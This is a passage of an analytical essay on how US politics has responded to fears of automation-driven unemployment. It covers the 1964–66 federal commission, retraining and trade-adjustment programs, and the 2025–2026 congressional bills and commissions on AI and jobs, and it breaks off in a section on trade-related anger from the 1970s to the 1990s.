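Economists were already arguing about that connection. The American Interest calls those who favored the structural explanation structuralists and those who favored the demand explanation expansionists. Charles Killingsworth of Michigan State University, the best-known structuralist, argued that automation had shifted demand for labor from people with little schooling to the well educated. Walter Heller, who chaired Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, argued that total spending was too low and that a tax cut would put most of the unemployed back to work. Reuther stood between the two camps and moved toward the structural side as factory jobs kept disappearing. McGee notes in *Confronting Automation* that the economists the Johnson administration consulted gave contested and sometimes contradictory advice.

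Structuralists expected a tax cut alone to raise the wages of scarce skilled workers, and then prices, while people with eight years of school stayed out of work. If the demand explanation was right, employers would hire whoever was available, and the groups with the highest unemployment would gain most.

Congress cut income taxes in February 1964, a few weeks before Johnson asked for the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress. Unemployment fell from 5.4 percent early that year to 4.1 percent at the end of 1965. The commission reported in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) that unemployment fell most among the least educated workers. During 1965 it dropped by 1.7 points, to 5.9 percent, among workers with no more than an eighth-grade education. It dropped by 0.7 points, to 4.1 percent, among those whose education ended with a high school diploma, and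 by 0.1 points, to 1.4 percent, among college graduates.

The commissioners explained this by comparing hiring to a "shapeup", the old dockside practice of lining men up each morning and picking a crew. If 100 workers line up with the best educated at the front and employers want 94, the six at the back have no work. Nearly all of them are poorly educated, so their lack of schooling seems to be the cause. Yet if spending rises and employers want 96, the next two in line are hired with no more schooling than they had before. A worker's place in line depends on education, but the number hired depends on total demand. On this account, a training program can move someone forward in the line, but the number left without work stays the same unless demand rises.

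The figures support the demand side, since the structuralists predicted that these people would be hardest to employ. But after the recovery the least schooled were still about four times as likely to be unemployed as college graduates. Military spending and the draft began to rise during 1965, so the tax cut may not have been the only cause of the recovery. The commissioners also acknowledged that inflation was becoming a danger at 4 percent unemployment, which a structuralist could take as a sign that employers were running short of suitable workers.

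### What the commissioners blamed

The commissioners rejected both complacency about the speed of technical change and the idea that the country was about to become so productive that jobs would be obsolete. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2 percent a year in the 35 years or so before 1947, and it grew by 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. The faster growth cut the time it took output per hour to double from about 36 years to about 22.

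That is a considerable acceleration, but much of it happened on farms. Without agriculture, growth went from 2 percent to 2.5 percent. The commissioners also considered a study of 20 major innovations, which found that the average time from discovery to commercial use had fallen from 37 years early in the century to 14 after 1945. A second study, of 12 innovations in four industries, found only a slight and unclear tendency for them to spread faster than before. The commissioners concluded that change had sped up without a sharp break, and that no such break was likely within ten years.

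The commissioners attributed the earlier high unemployment to slow growth in output. To keep unemployment from rising, output has to grow as fast as productivity and the labor force combined, minus any decline in working hours. With productivity rising 3.2 percent a year and the labor force expected to grow 1.9 percent, output must grow about 5 percent a year before allowing for shorter hours. The commissioners used 2.8 percent for productivity instead, because their target covered the whole economy, including government. National accounts value most government work at what it costs, so they show no productivity gain for it.

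| Percent a year | Private productivity rate | Commission's whole-economy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Plus growth in the labor force | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Less fall in hours per worker | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Output growth that holds unemployment steady | 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The commissioners rounded their result, the yearly growth needed to keep unemployment from rising, to "in excess of 4 percent" and pointed out that the American economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5 percent for long. If output had grown by 3.5 percent a year from 1966, unemployment would have risen by a little under one point a year, from 4 percent to about 8 percent in five years, even with no change in the pace of invention.

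The same calculation accounts for the rise in unemployment in the 1950s. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew only 2.4 percent a year. The commissioners calculated that another 0.4 points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising. Over seven years that comes to 2.8 points, close to the 2.7-point rise in unemployment, from 2.9 to 5.6 percent. They called the high unemployment that led to their appointment "the consequence of passive public policy".

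The commissioners' figures imply that output per hour rose only about 1.7 percent a year in those years, well below the postwar average, though they did not draw that conclusion. By their account, growth of 2.8 percent would have been enough to keep unemployment from rising, with the labor force growing 1.5 percent a year and hours falling by about a third of a point. They also wrote that productivity was growing faster than usual in the late 1950s, which seems inconsistent with these figures, and their case is stronger without that claim. Unemployment rose while productivity was growing slowly and fell after 1961 while it was growing fast, the opposite of what we would expect if machines were to blame. This is not proof, because weak demand can itself slow productivity growth when firms keep staff they do not need. But it does count against *The Triple Revolution*, which blamed the rapid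 gains of the early 1960s for unemployment that was already falling.

The calculation also shows four ways to hold unemployment down: slower productivity growth, a smaller labor force, shorter hours or faster output growth. The commissioners called the first "utterly self-defeating", because it would hold back living standards and wages. They expected hours to keep falling slowly. Faster output growth was the one they thought government could and should deliver, through taxes, spending and credit.

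The commissioners denied that automation caused the general problem of unemployment, but they thought technology helped determine who lost work and where. They therefore proposed considerable help for the people it harmed, including an income floor and government as employer of last resort.

### Why the subject disappeared

The debate ended "almost in an instant" after the report, according to The American Interest. Unemployment kept falling, reaching 3.4 percent by the end of the decade. This episode is the main evidence for the view that concern follows the jobless rate.

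| Date | Event | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| October 1955 | Patman's hearings | 4.3% |
| June 1960 | Kennedy in Grand Rapids | 5.4% |
| May 1961 | Peak after the recession | 7.1% |
| February 1962 | Kennedy's "major domestic challenge" | 5.5% |
| July 1963 | Javits's resolution | 5.6% |
| August 1964 | Congress creates the commission | 5.1% |
| February 1966 | Commission reports | 4.0% |

Concern about automation followed unemployment less closely than the usual account suggests. Patman opened his hearings when unemployment was nearly as low as it was when the commissioners issued their report. Congress acted in 1964, three years after unemployment peaked, when the rate was already falling. High unemployment that lasted through a recovery, when people expected it to go away, seems to have turned automation from a topic for experts into a campaign issue. If so, a short recession would not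 have been enough to do this, and a few good months would not have ended the concern.

The American Interest credits "LBJ's war" in Vietnam with the fall in unemployment, but the rate had already dropped to 4.1 percent at the end of 1965, about two-thirds of the way from 5.4 to 3.4 percent, before most of the military spending arrived. The tax cut probably deserves more of the credit for that part. The war did bring the rate down further and, like civil rights, gave the public something else to argue about. Bell, a commission member, had maintained that any modern government willing to use its budget could have full employment "without war", but this was not tried for long. The commissioners warned that a short-run need for defense spending should not lull the country "into forgetfulness".

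Unemployment fell, a war took over the news, and an official commission that included union leaders declared that machines were not to blame, all at about the same time. We cannot tell from this one episode which of these ended the concern. Low unemployment may help the concern fade, but high unemployment does not reliably bring it back. Automation stayed out of national politics even when unemployment rose steeply after the 1973–74 recession.

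### The argument as people make it now

James Pethokoukis, an economics writer at the American Enterprise Institute, has held this view most persistently. *The AI Revolution* (Pethokoukis, 2024) attributes the revival of automation fear in the 2010s to the slow fall in unemployment after the financial crisis, along with smartphones and advances in machine learning. He writes that it was tempting to "connect the dots", but unemployment then fell to its lowest in decades and jobs did not collapse. He returned to the theme in November 2026 with *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, which starts from the premise that "here again" low unemployment and spiking fears have arrived together, and that history may have a lesson for the worriers.

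Pethokoukis (2026) accepts in *The end of work?* that AI would be the central issue of the 2028 election if it automated most office tasks within 18 months and caused huge disruption in the job market. Even without that, he expects America's technological future to be an inescapable subject in the campaign. But he thinks predictions of "white-collar carnage" have become their own genre.

Frazier draws on 1955 to argue that innovation "results in disruption primarily when overall economic opportunity contracts", so lawmakers should make it easier to start and expand businesses and worry less about restricting AI. His history gives this some support, since the hearings and the commission both put growth first. But he also commends the 1955 members' demand that companies pay toward the costs of displacement, which goes well beyond waiting for the economy to recover, and he notes that AI companies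 now face minimal obligations of that kind.

Others use the period to argue against predictions that technology will cause unemployment. A commentary in The Washington Times (2026) pairs Kennedy's 1962 remark with Dario Amodei's warning about AI and unemployment, and concludes that history refutes such predictions. Brookings' *For the last time, robots do not cause unemployment* starts with the 1964 memorandum and follows the economy to 2007. By then, median household income had risen by about 75 percent, women's median earnings had more than doubled since 1969, and unemployment was no higher than 5 percent.

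These writers are mostly making an economic claim, that the forecasts were wrong. The political claim, that the public stops worrying when jobs are plentiful, needs separate evidence, and current opinion does not fit it well. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports that Americans put their chance of losing their job in the next five years at 22 percent on average, higher than during the financial crisis. Nearly one in five workers think AI or automation is likely to replace them. People worried about machines in 1961 because many of their neighbors were out of work, but in 2026, as Pethokoukis says, they are worried while unemployment is low. A fall in unemployment therefore cannot be what calms them. They would have to stop believing the forecasts, perhaps after some years in which the forecasts fail. That could well happen, but it would differ from what happened in the 1960s.

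It is unclear how much the error of 1964 proves about AI. Free Systems argues that the experts of 1964 were badly wrong about displacement and treats the memorandum as a warning against confident forecasting, but adds that AI really does feel different to anyone who has used coding agents. The commissioners could check the forecasts against machines already in use, which neither side of the present argument can do for systems that have not been built. They expected most technology that would matter within ten years to be in "a readily identifiable stage of commercial development" already. The United States had only about 16,000 computers in the mid-1960s, and the commissioners were right about the next ten years.

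### Who the recovery left out

The first reply to the optimists is that average unemployment in the 1960s understated how many people were affected. In 1964 an average of 3.9 million people were out of work, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point in the year. Between a third and a half of those 14.1 million, or 5 to 7 million people, had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely. This happened while the unemployment rate was falling and those who blamed weak demand for unemployment were winning the argument.

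Many of them found other work, but coal miners and farm workers had much more trouble. Employment in coal mining fell by 46 percent between 1947 and 1954, mostly in places with no other large employer. Howard Bowen, the commission's chairman, wrote in his introduction that "Appalachia is evidence of our failure to cope with it". On farms, output per hour rose 5.7 percent a year while production rose only 1.4 percent, and the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Those who left with a good education did well, but the commissioners wrote that too many others "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto".

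Black workers were heavily represented among them. Mechanical cotton pickers and harvesters pushed families off the land, and they reached the cities just as growth slowed and semiskilled factory jobs were disappearing. Unemployment among nonwhite workers in 1964 was 9.8 percent, about twice the white rate. Assuming national unemployment of only 3 percent in 1975, the commissioners estimated that the nonwhite rate would still be about two and a half times as high, even if nonwhite workers kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace.

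As a defender of the demand explanation could point out, all these people would have been worse off in a slump. Tight labor markets helped the least educated most, as the 1965 figures show. But a job opening in Detroit was of limited use to a 50-year-old miner in West Virginia whose house nobody would buy. Akst reached a similar conclusion about the period. The Lowy Institute's *Are robots killing jobs?* quotes him as writing that automation did not upend the logic of the economy but "did disproportionate harm to less-skilled workers". The longer record is also mixed. In the Brookings figures, the median working-age man's earnings rose by about a third between 1964 and 2007, but most of that gain came in the 1960s.

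The other reply came from inside the commission. Reuther, Beirne and Hayes signed the report but added a comment, joined by Young and Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, saying that the report "lacks the tone of urgency" its subject required. They pointed out that the trend rate of productivity growth had risen by more than half since the war and that the labor force was about to grow faster too. They did not dispute the demand explanation, and they agreed that the problems of the next decade "will not be unsolvable economically", but they called the obstacles "essentially political". They wrote that the country moved quickly when it faced a military challenge and showed no comparable urgency about hardship at home. Two business members, Philip Sporn and Patrick Haggerty, complained in a separate comment that the report gave too little weight to what technology had done for living standards.

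The union members were right to worry about urgency. The commissioners had insisted that falling unemployment did not change their recommendations, which would stay relevant for many years, but Congress shelved most of them. By 1966 a politician who wanted to help displaced miners could no longer point to a national jobless rate of 7 percent, and the miners were too few and lived in too few states to keep the subject in national politics.

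## The case that Congress answers with commissions and retraining: 1962 to 2026

Congress created the 1964 commission but enacted few of its proposals as written. Many people expect Congress to respond to AI the same way, with more studies, some training money and little else. They reason that a commission costs almost nothing, and that senators who disagree about whether machines cause unemployment can all vote for one. A training program costs more, but it requires nothing of employers and doesn't slow automation. An income floor costs billions of dollars a year, and its sponsors have to say who deserves the money.

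The record fits this view well for measures that politicians justified by citing automation, but less well for measures that Congress passed for other reasons, several of which were much larger.

### The training act of 1962

In 1961 a House subcommittee under Elmer Holland, a Pennsylvania Democrat, held hearings on unemployment and the impact of automation. Congress then passed the Manpower Development and Training Act with votes from both parties, and Kennedy signed it on March 15, 1962, when unemployment was 5.6 percent. The act authorized $435 million over three years, about $4.7 billion in today's dollars. Its main purpose was to retrain experienced workers whose skills had become obsolete.

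State employment offices identified trades with labor shortages and picked the trainees. Public vocational schools did most of the teaching. The federal government paid for the courses and gave trainees a weekly allowance of about the state's average unemployment benefit for up to a year. At first the allowances went mainly to heads of families with at least three years of work experience. Firms could also get money for on-the-job training. The same act ordered the labor secretary to study the effects of automation, so Congress had combined research and retraining in one law two years before it created a commission.

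The program enrolled about 34,000 people in its first fiscal year, 78,000 in fiscal 1964 and 265,000 in fiscal 1967, close to its peak. In 1964, 5 to 7 million people lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely, so the program had between one and two places for every hundred of them.

The trainees also changed. As the economy recovered, experienced workers found jobs without help, while many of those still unemployed could not read well enough to start a course. In 1963 Congress added basic schooling and more places for young people. In 1966 the Labor Department set a target that 65 percent of trainees be "disadvantaged", meaning poor people without suitable work who were also school dropouts, members of minorities, disabled, under 22 or over 44. This was a sensible use of the money, but a program designed for workers such as laid-off machinists had become part of the War on Poverty. About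 2 million people had enrolled by 1973, when Congress replaced the program.

The training's effect on their earnings is hard to measure. Suppose a man normally earns $4,000 a year, earns $3,000 in the year he loses his job and enrolls, and earns $4,200 two years later. Comparing his earnings before and after the course suggests a gain of $1,200. But he would probably have found a job and returned to about $4,000 without the course, so the true gain is nearer $200. The economist Orley Ashenfelter identified this dip in earnings before training in a 1978 study, which used Social Security records to compare people who trained in 1964 with similar workers who did not. He estimated that men gained $150 to $500 a year at first and about half as much after five years. Women gained $300 to $600 a year, and their gains showed no sign of shrinking.

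Those gains are modest but real, though the estimates depend a good deal on how well the comparison group matches the trainees. They also don't show whether training reduced overall unemployment or only moved trainees ahead of other job seekers in the hiring line the commissioners described.

### Help for workers who lose jobs to imports

Seven months after the training act, Kennedy signed the Trade Expansion Act, which gave him power to cut tariffs. To win over the unions, he had included Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lost their jobs to imports. It offered training, help with moving, and up to a year of payments at 65 percent of a worker's former wage, which was better than most unemployment benefits.

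Very few workers could get the aid. They had to convince the Tariff Commission, a federal agency, that a tariff cut was the major cause of a rise in imports and that those imports were the major cause of their unemployment. A shoe worker whose factory closed because of Italian imports could be denied aid if those imports had risen mainly because Italian factories had become more efficient. The Commission rejected every worker petition until November 1969, and only about 50,000 workers qualified before Congress rewrote the rules.

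The Trade Act of 1974 required only that imports had "contributed importantly" to layoffs for workers to qualify for Trade Adjustment Assistance. In 1980 more than half a million people, many of them auto workers, drew payments at a cost of about $1.6 billion. Congress cut the benefits the following year at President Ronald Reagan's request. Later Congresses expanded and renewed the program several times but eventually let its authority lapse, and the Labor Department stopped certifying new groups of workers on July 1, 2022.

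Congress never set up a program like trade assistance for people displaced by machines. After 1974, a steelworker who lost a job to Japanese steel could get trade assistance, while a neighbor who lost one to a new furnace got ordinary unemployment insurance. Judging by the trade program's first seven years, a similar law might not have helped the neighbor much. Proving that a machine caused a layoff is probably even harder than proving that imports did, since the machine may be in a competitor's plant.

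The two best-known evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance disagree. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica found that, four years on, participants were earning about $3,300 a year less than similar people who had claimed unemployment insurance. In 2018 the economist Benjamin Hyman compared groups of workers whose petitions went to lenient federal investigators with groups whose petitions went to strict ones, since which investigator a group gets is partly luck. He found that approval raised a worker's earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, though the yearly gain had faded to nothing by the end.

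Hyman's estimate seems more convincing, because people who take up retraining often have the worst prospects, and matching on past earnings may miss that. Four years is also a short time to judge a program that keeps people in class for up to two years. But even by the favorable estimate, the training did not permanently restore what these workers had lost.

### What became of the 1966 recommendations

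The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress proposed much more than retraining. Prout (2023), in *Guaranteed Income? 14th Grade?*, an article excerpted on Bunk, writes that its proposals were "ultimately shelved amid economic shifts and political caution". That is true of the months after the report, but several of the proposals came back over the next fifteen years, usually with a different justification.

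The commissioners wanted government to act as employer of last resort, and suggested starting with about 500,000 public jobs in places such as hospitals, schools and parks, at a cost of $2 billion a year. Johnson did not act on the proposal. In December 1970 President Richard Nixon vetoed a bill that would have created permanent public jobs, but seven months later, with unemployment around 6 percent, he signed a two-year jobs program worth $2.25 billion. The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973 replaced the 1962 training act and also paid for public jobs. Congress funded more of these jobs after the deep recession of 1973–75, and by 1978 about 750,000 people held them.

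That is 50 percent more than the commissioners had suggested starting with. The program soon ran into trouble because some city governments used the federal money for workers they would have hired anyway, and newspapers found cases of waste and patronage. Congress tightened the rules in 1978, and Reagan ended the jobs in 1981. Congress also passed the Humphrey-Hawkins Act in 1978. Early drafts included an enforceable right to a job, but the final version set only a goal of 4 percent unemployment. So the country did try public employment on the scale the commissioners proposed, but it did so because of a recession and only for a few years. This episode supports the view that reform follows unemployment at least as well as the view that Congress responds only with studies and retraining.

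The commissioners asked Congress to examine a minimum income allowance, for example through a negative income tax, under which the tax system pays families below a certain income instead of taxing them. Johnson responded in January 1968 by appointing another commission, on income maintenance, led by the railroad executive Ben Heineman. It reported in November 1969, when Nixon was president, and proposed paying $2,400 a year to a family of four with no other income, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar the family earned.

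Nixon had already announced his own version, the Family Assistance Plan, that August. It would have paid the same family $1,600. The family could have earned $720 with no cut in benefits, and would then have lost 50 cents in benefits for each additional dollar it earned.

| Family of four earns | Heineman payment | Total income | Nixon payment | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
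| $2,000 | $1,400 | $3,400 | $960 | $2,960 |
| $3,920 | $440 | $4,360 | $0 | $3,920 |

The House passed Nixon's plan in April 1970 by 243 to 155, but it died in the Senate Finance Committee. Conservatives there thought it would put millions more people on welfare. Welfare rights groups and some liberals thought $1,600 was far too little, since the poverty line for a family of four was about $3,700. The House passed a revised version in 1971, and in 1972 Congress dropped the family payments but kept a guaranteed income for the elderly, blind and disabled, now called Supplemental Security Income. Nixon had argued for the plan as a way to fix welfare and help the working poor, and automation played little part in the debate. The income floor got much closer to becoming law as welfare reform than it ever had as a response to automation.

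The commissioners also wanted fourteen years of free public schooling, two beyond high school. Congress never enacted this, but in 1972 it created the grants to low-income students now called Pell Grants, and the states rapidly opened community colleges. Enrollment in two-year colleges rose from a little over 1 million in 1965 to nearly 4 million in 1975, mostly at low fees. Presidents Barack Obama and Joe Biden later unsuccessfully proposed free community college nationwide, but Tennessee and some other states have adopted versions of it.

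A computerized national system for matching people to jobs developed piecemeal. In 1968 Baltimore started a "job bank," a computer-printed daily list of openings for employment offices, and most large cities soon had one. Staff still matched people to jobs by hand. The Labor Department ran a national website, America's Job Bank, from the mid-1990s until 2007, by which time private sites had taken over much of the market.

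The proposal to move the employment offices from the states to the federal government failed. The federal government had run them during the Second World War and returned them in 1946. Supporters of a national service argued that job markets cross state lines, but governors and state officials had little reason to give up their offices. The commissioners also wanted to make relocation aid permanent. Pilot projects under the training act moved several thousand workers from declining areas in the late 1960s, but Congress kept the aid only for particular groups, chiefly workers who qualified for trade assistance.

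### Notice before a layoff

The main federal law of the 1980s on lost jobs, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988, requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. It did not create a study or a training program. Bills requiring advance notice had been before Congress since 1974. Reagan vetoed a trade bill in May 1988 partly because it contained the requirement. Congress then passed the requirement separately, by margins large enough to override another veto, and he let it become law without signing it. It was an election year, and many factory towns had just been through a decade of closings.

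The law applies whatever the cause of the layoff, so nobody has to prove that a machine was responsible. Employers are still free to close the plant. In 2003 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the closings and mass layoffs of 2001. It found that the law covered only about a quarter of them and that employers had given notice in only about a third of those, or roughly one in twelve overall.

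### The case that reformers built something lasting

In *Chasing Automation*, Prout judges the reformers more favorably than the word "shelved" suggests. Over the more than four decades the book covers, their defeats look smaller beside the laws they left behind. Workers who lose their jobs to AI will rely on unemployment insurance from 1935, public employment offices from 1933 and a federal training system that dates from 1962. Congress has replaced the training law several times, most recently in 2014, but has never abolished the system.

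One objection to this reading is that the programs that survived are small. The United States spends about a tenth of one percent of its national income on training, job placement and similar help, less than nearly any other rich country. The most useful of these laws, unemployment insurance, resulted more from the Depression than from fear of machines.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The view that Congress answers with commissions and retraining is quite accurate when the stated problem is automation. Prout describes the measures that accumulate when reformers use every opening, including depressions, trade bills and welfare reform. If large measures pass this way, the AI bills most likely to matter would be those whose sponsors can also defend them without mentioning AI.

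### The present bills and commissions

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI policy research center GovAI, reviews the six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly aim to assess or address the effect of AI on work. The bills focus mainly on better data and support for training.

The earliest bill in the debate over data is the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced on November 5, 2025. It would require publicly traded companies, federal agencies and some private firms to report every quarter on layoffs, hiring, unfilled positions and retraining connected to AI, and the Labor Department would publish the totals. In the announcement from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025), Hawley cited projections that AI could push unemployment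 to 10 or 20 percent within five years. Reporting requirements are a mild response to that forecast. The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, and American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists it there with no funding.

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, sponsored by Indiana Republican Jim Banks with co-sponsors from both parties, has advanced a little further. It would pay for surveys, forecasts and a research hub at the Labor Department, and would require employers to disclose in their WARN Act notices when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. It authorizes a total of $53.5 million through 2030. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that witnesses largely played down the risk of mass unemployment at a hearing Banks chaired on July 29, 2026. One witness, Liya Palagashvili of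 the Mercatus Center, said hiring of young workers in exposed fields had slowed, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI. Another, Ken Clark, who runs a workforce organization in Indianapolis, thought the greater danger was losing the junior jobs in which people gain experience.

Members of Congress have long responded to fears about automation by asking for better data, as Wagner did in 1928 and Patman's subcommittee did in 1955. Such data could well be useful, but GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Trade assistance faltered for years over a similar question about what caused layoffs. Employers would also be reporting on themselves, and if only one in twelve closings or mass layoffs leads to a WARN notice, as in 2001, adding a line about AI to the notice would leave most of them uncounted.

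The AI Workforce Training Act, a House bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would give employers a tax credit for 30 percent of their spending on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. Unlike the 1962 act, which paid unemployed people to learn a new trade, the credit would go to employers for training current staff, so it would not help people who have already lost their jobs. The tracker lists the bill at the House Ways and Means Committee.

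### Two new commissions

Warner has also joined Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, in proposing a commission. Their Economy of the Future Commission Act, introduced on March 11, 2026, would bring together members of Congress and experts from industry, universities and government (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers*, 2026). The commission would publish an interim report within seven months and legislative recommendations within thirteen, on topics including training, unemployment insurance and taxes. The 1964 commission had about the same timetable but no members of Congress. Google, Meta, Microsoft and IBM have endorsed the bill, whereas in 1965 IBM's head took no part in recommendations on computers.

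A private commission is already at work. Gina Raimondo, a former Democratic commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican Speaker of the House, launched it on June 11, 2026, at the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute. They named 20 commissioners in September, and the final report is due in 2027, according to City Colleges of Chicago's *AEI-Urban Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* (2026). On its website, the Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce*, the commission asks philanthropists and companies for donations and mentions a chance to inform presidential platforms.

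Union presidents hold a smaller share of the seats than they did in the 1960s. Three of the 14 commissioners in 1966 were union presidents, and they wrote the comment complaining about the lack of urgency. The new commission has one among its 20 members, Claude Cummings Jr. of the Communications Workers of America, the union Joseph Beirne led when he served on the earlier commission. Two weeks after the commissioners were named, and before the final report, Raimondo endorsed a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, that would tax the technology industry to pay for training and a stronger safety net (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, *Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026).

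### The larger proposals

Kelly's bill is one of several that go beyond data and study. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) on October 23, 2026. It would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, where some now stop at 12. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. Since the Second World War, national unemployment has been that high only in the mid-1970s, the early 1980s, the years after the 2008 financial crisis and 2020, so the slump of 1961 would not have triggered the longer benefits.

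The bill also contains an allowance for jobseekers whom ordinary insurance misses, such as gig workers, and "transition wages" for people who retrain after losing work to AI. Most of the bill would help any unemployed person and could pass in a recession as a reform of unemployment insurance. The transition wages are more like trade assistance, and officials may again have to decide which layoffs qualify. Wyden's co-sponsors, Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren, are all Democrats. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) calls the text a draft, although CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reported that he had introduced it. The published copy has no bill number.

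On September 17, 2026, Representative Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee that she first offered in 2021. It calls for federally funded, locally run public jobs for every adult who wants one. The wage would be at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). This goes further than the 1966 proposal, which was for people who could not find other work. But the resolution would only put the House on record as favoring the idea, without creating any jobs. The Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley's *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026) bases the case on Black unemployment and the civil rights movement, and reporters made the connection to AI.

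A bill that Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in August does make AI the reason for public jobs. It would tax large AI companies' sales and give the money to a Work Protection Administration, which would make grants for building housing, modernizing infrastructure and caring for children and the elderly. It would be easier to determine who owes Casar's tax, which would fall on firms that sell AI, than O'Mahoney's 1940 tax, which would have fallen on any firm with a small payroll. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) argues, as supporters of the 1940 tax did, that the tax system favors employers who replace workers with machines.

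| Measure | Type | Size | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training act, 1962 | Training and allowances for the unemployed | $435 million over three years | In force until 1973 |
| Federal commission, 1964 | Study | 14 members, about a year | Reported in February 1966 |
| Hawley–Warner | Employer reports on AI layoffs | No money attached | In committee, November 2025 |
| PREPARE Act | Data and forecasts | $53.5 million through 2030 | Committee hearing, July 2026 |
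| AI Workforce Training Act | Tax credit for employers | Up to $2,500 per employee a year | In committee |
| Warner–Rounds | Federal commission | 13 months | Introduced in March 2026 |
| Raimondo–Ryan | Private commission | 20 members, about a year | Final report due in 2027 |
| Wyden | Unemployment insurance | Up to 52 weeks of benefits | Text released in October 2026 |
| Pressley | Job guarantee | Every adult seeking work | Reintroduced in September 2026 |

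After inflation, the 1962 act authorized nearly 90 times as much as the PREPARE Act would, and over a shorter period. The comparison is a little unfair, since the PREPARE Act would pay for measurement and the 1962 act paid mostly for courses. But among these measures, all those with bipartisan sponsors are for data or study, whereas in 1962 both parties voted for a large training program before any commission had met. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

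The sponsors of the larger bills seem to have avoided one weakness of the 1966 proposals, which reached Congress after unemployment had fallen and the pressure to act was gone. Wyden's benefits would last longer when unemployment rose, and Casar's tax rate would rise with it, so neither would need a new vote in a crisis. GovAI recommends policies that can scale with the effects of AI, and Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of job loss is no excuse for inaction. The Extended Unemployment Compensation Act of 1970 is a precedent, since it added weeks of benefits automatically when unemployment was high. Congress has still had to vote for temporary extensions in every major recession since, because the automatic ones were too small or started too late.

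## The case that anger over lost jobs turns to trade and immigration: 1970s to 2016

Since 1962 Congress has offered special help to workers who lose their jobs to imports, but never to workers who lose them to machines. Machines eliminated many factory jobs over the next half century, but the presidential candidates who campaigned on the losses talked about Japan, then Mexico, then China. On this view, AI will cost people their jobs and the anger will change how people vote, but much of it will be directed at foreigners.

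The first claim in this argument is that losing work to machines changes how people vote, which economists have tested with local data. The second is that voters or politicians then blame foreigners for the lost work, and the evidence for that comes mostly from the campaigns themselves.

### Japan, Mexico and China

The unions had accepted Kennedy's tariff cuts in 1962, but by 1971 the AFL-CIO wanted quotas on most imports. The bill it backed, sponsored by Senator Vance Hartke of Indiana and Representative James Burke of Massachusetts, would also have let the president stop American firms from sending capital and patents abroad. Congress did not pass it.

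By 1980 the argument was about cars, as expensive gasoline had pushed buyers toward small Japanese models and Detroit was laying off workers in huge numbers. Ronald Reagan, usually a free trader, told auto workers while campaigning that imports of Japanese cars had to slow, and in 1981 Japan agreed to limit its car exports to 1.68 million a year. Walter Mondale, preparing his own run for president, asked whether American children would end up sweeping up around Japanese computers. In June 1982 a Chrysler foreman and his stepson beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, to death in Detroit. A witness said the foreman had blamed people like Chin for the lost jobs.

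The argument left out the rise in output per worker, which was large in steel. American mills made about 112 million tons of steel in both 1980 and 2000, but the number of workers fell from roughly 400,000 to 150,000. Arithmetically, higher output per worker accounts for the whole fall in jobs. Imports still mattered, because they took the growth in demand that might have kept more steelworkers employed.

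In 1992 the debate over trade turned to Mexico. Ross Perot, running for president as an independent, said in a debate that the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) would produce "a giant sucking sound" of jobs going south, because a factory there could pay a dollar an hour. Perot won 19 percent of the vote, though he campaigned at least as hard on the federal deficit. Congress approved NAFTA in 1993, with most House Democrats voting against President Bill Clinton, a fellow Democrat. Pat Buchanan, who challenged President George H. W. Bush for the Republican nomination in 1992, opposed both trade deals and immigration, and won the New Hampshire primary on that platform in 1996.

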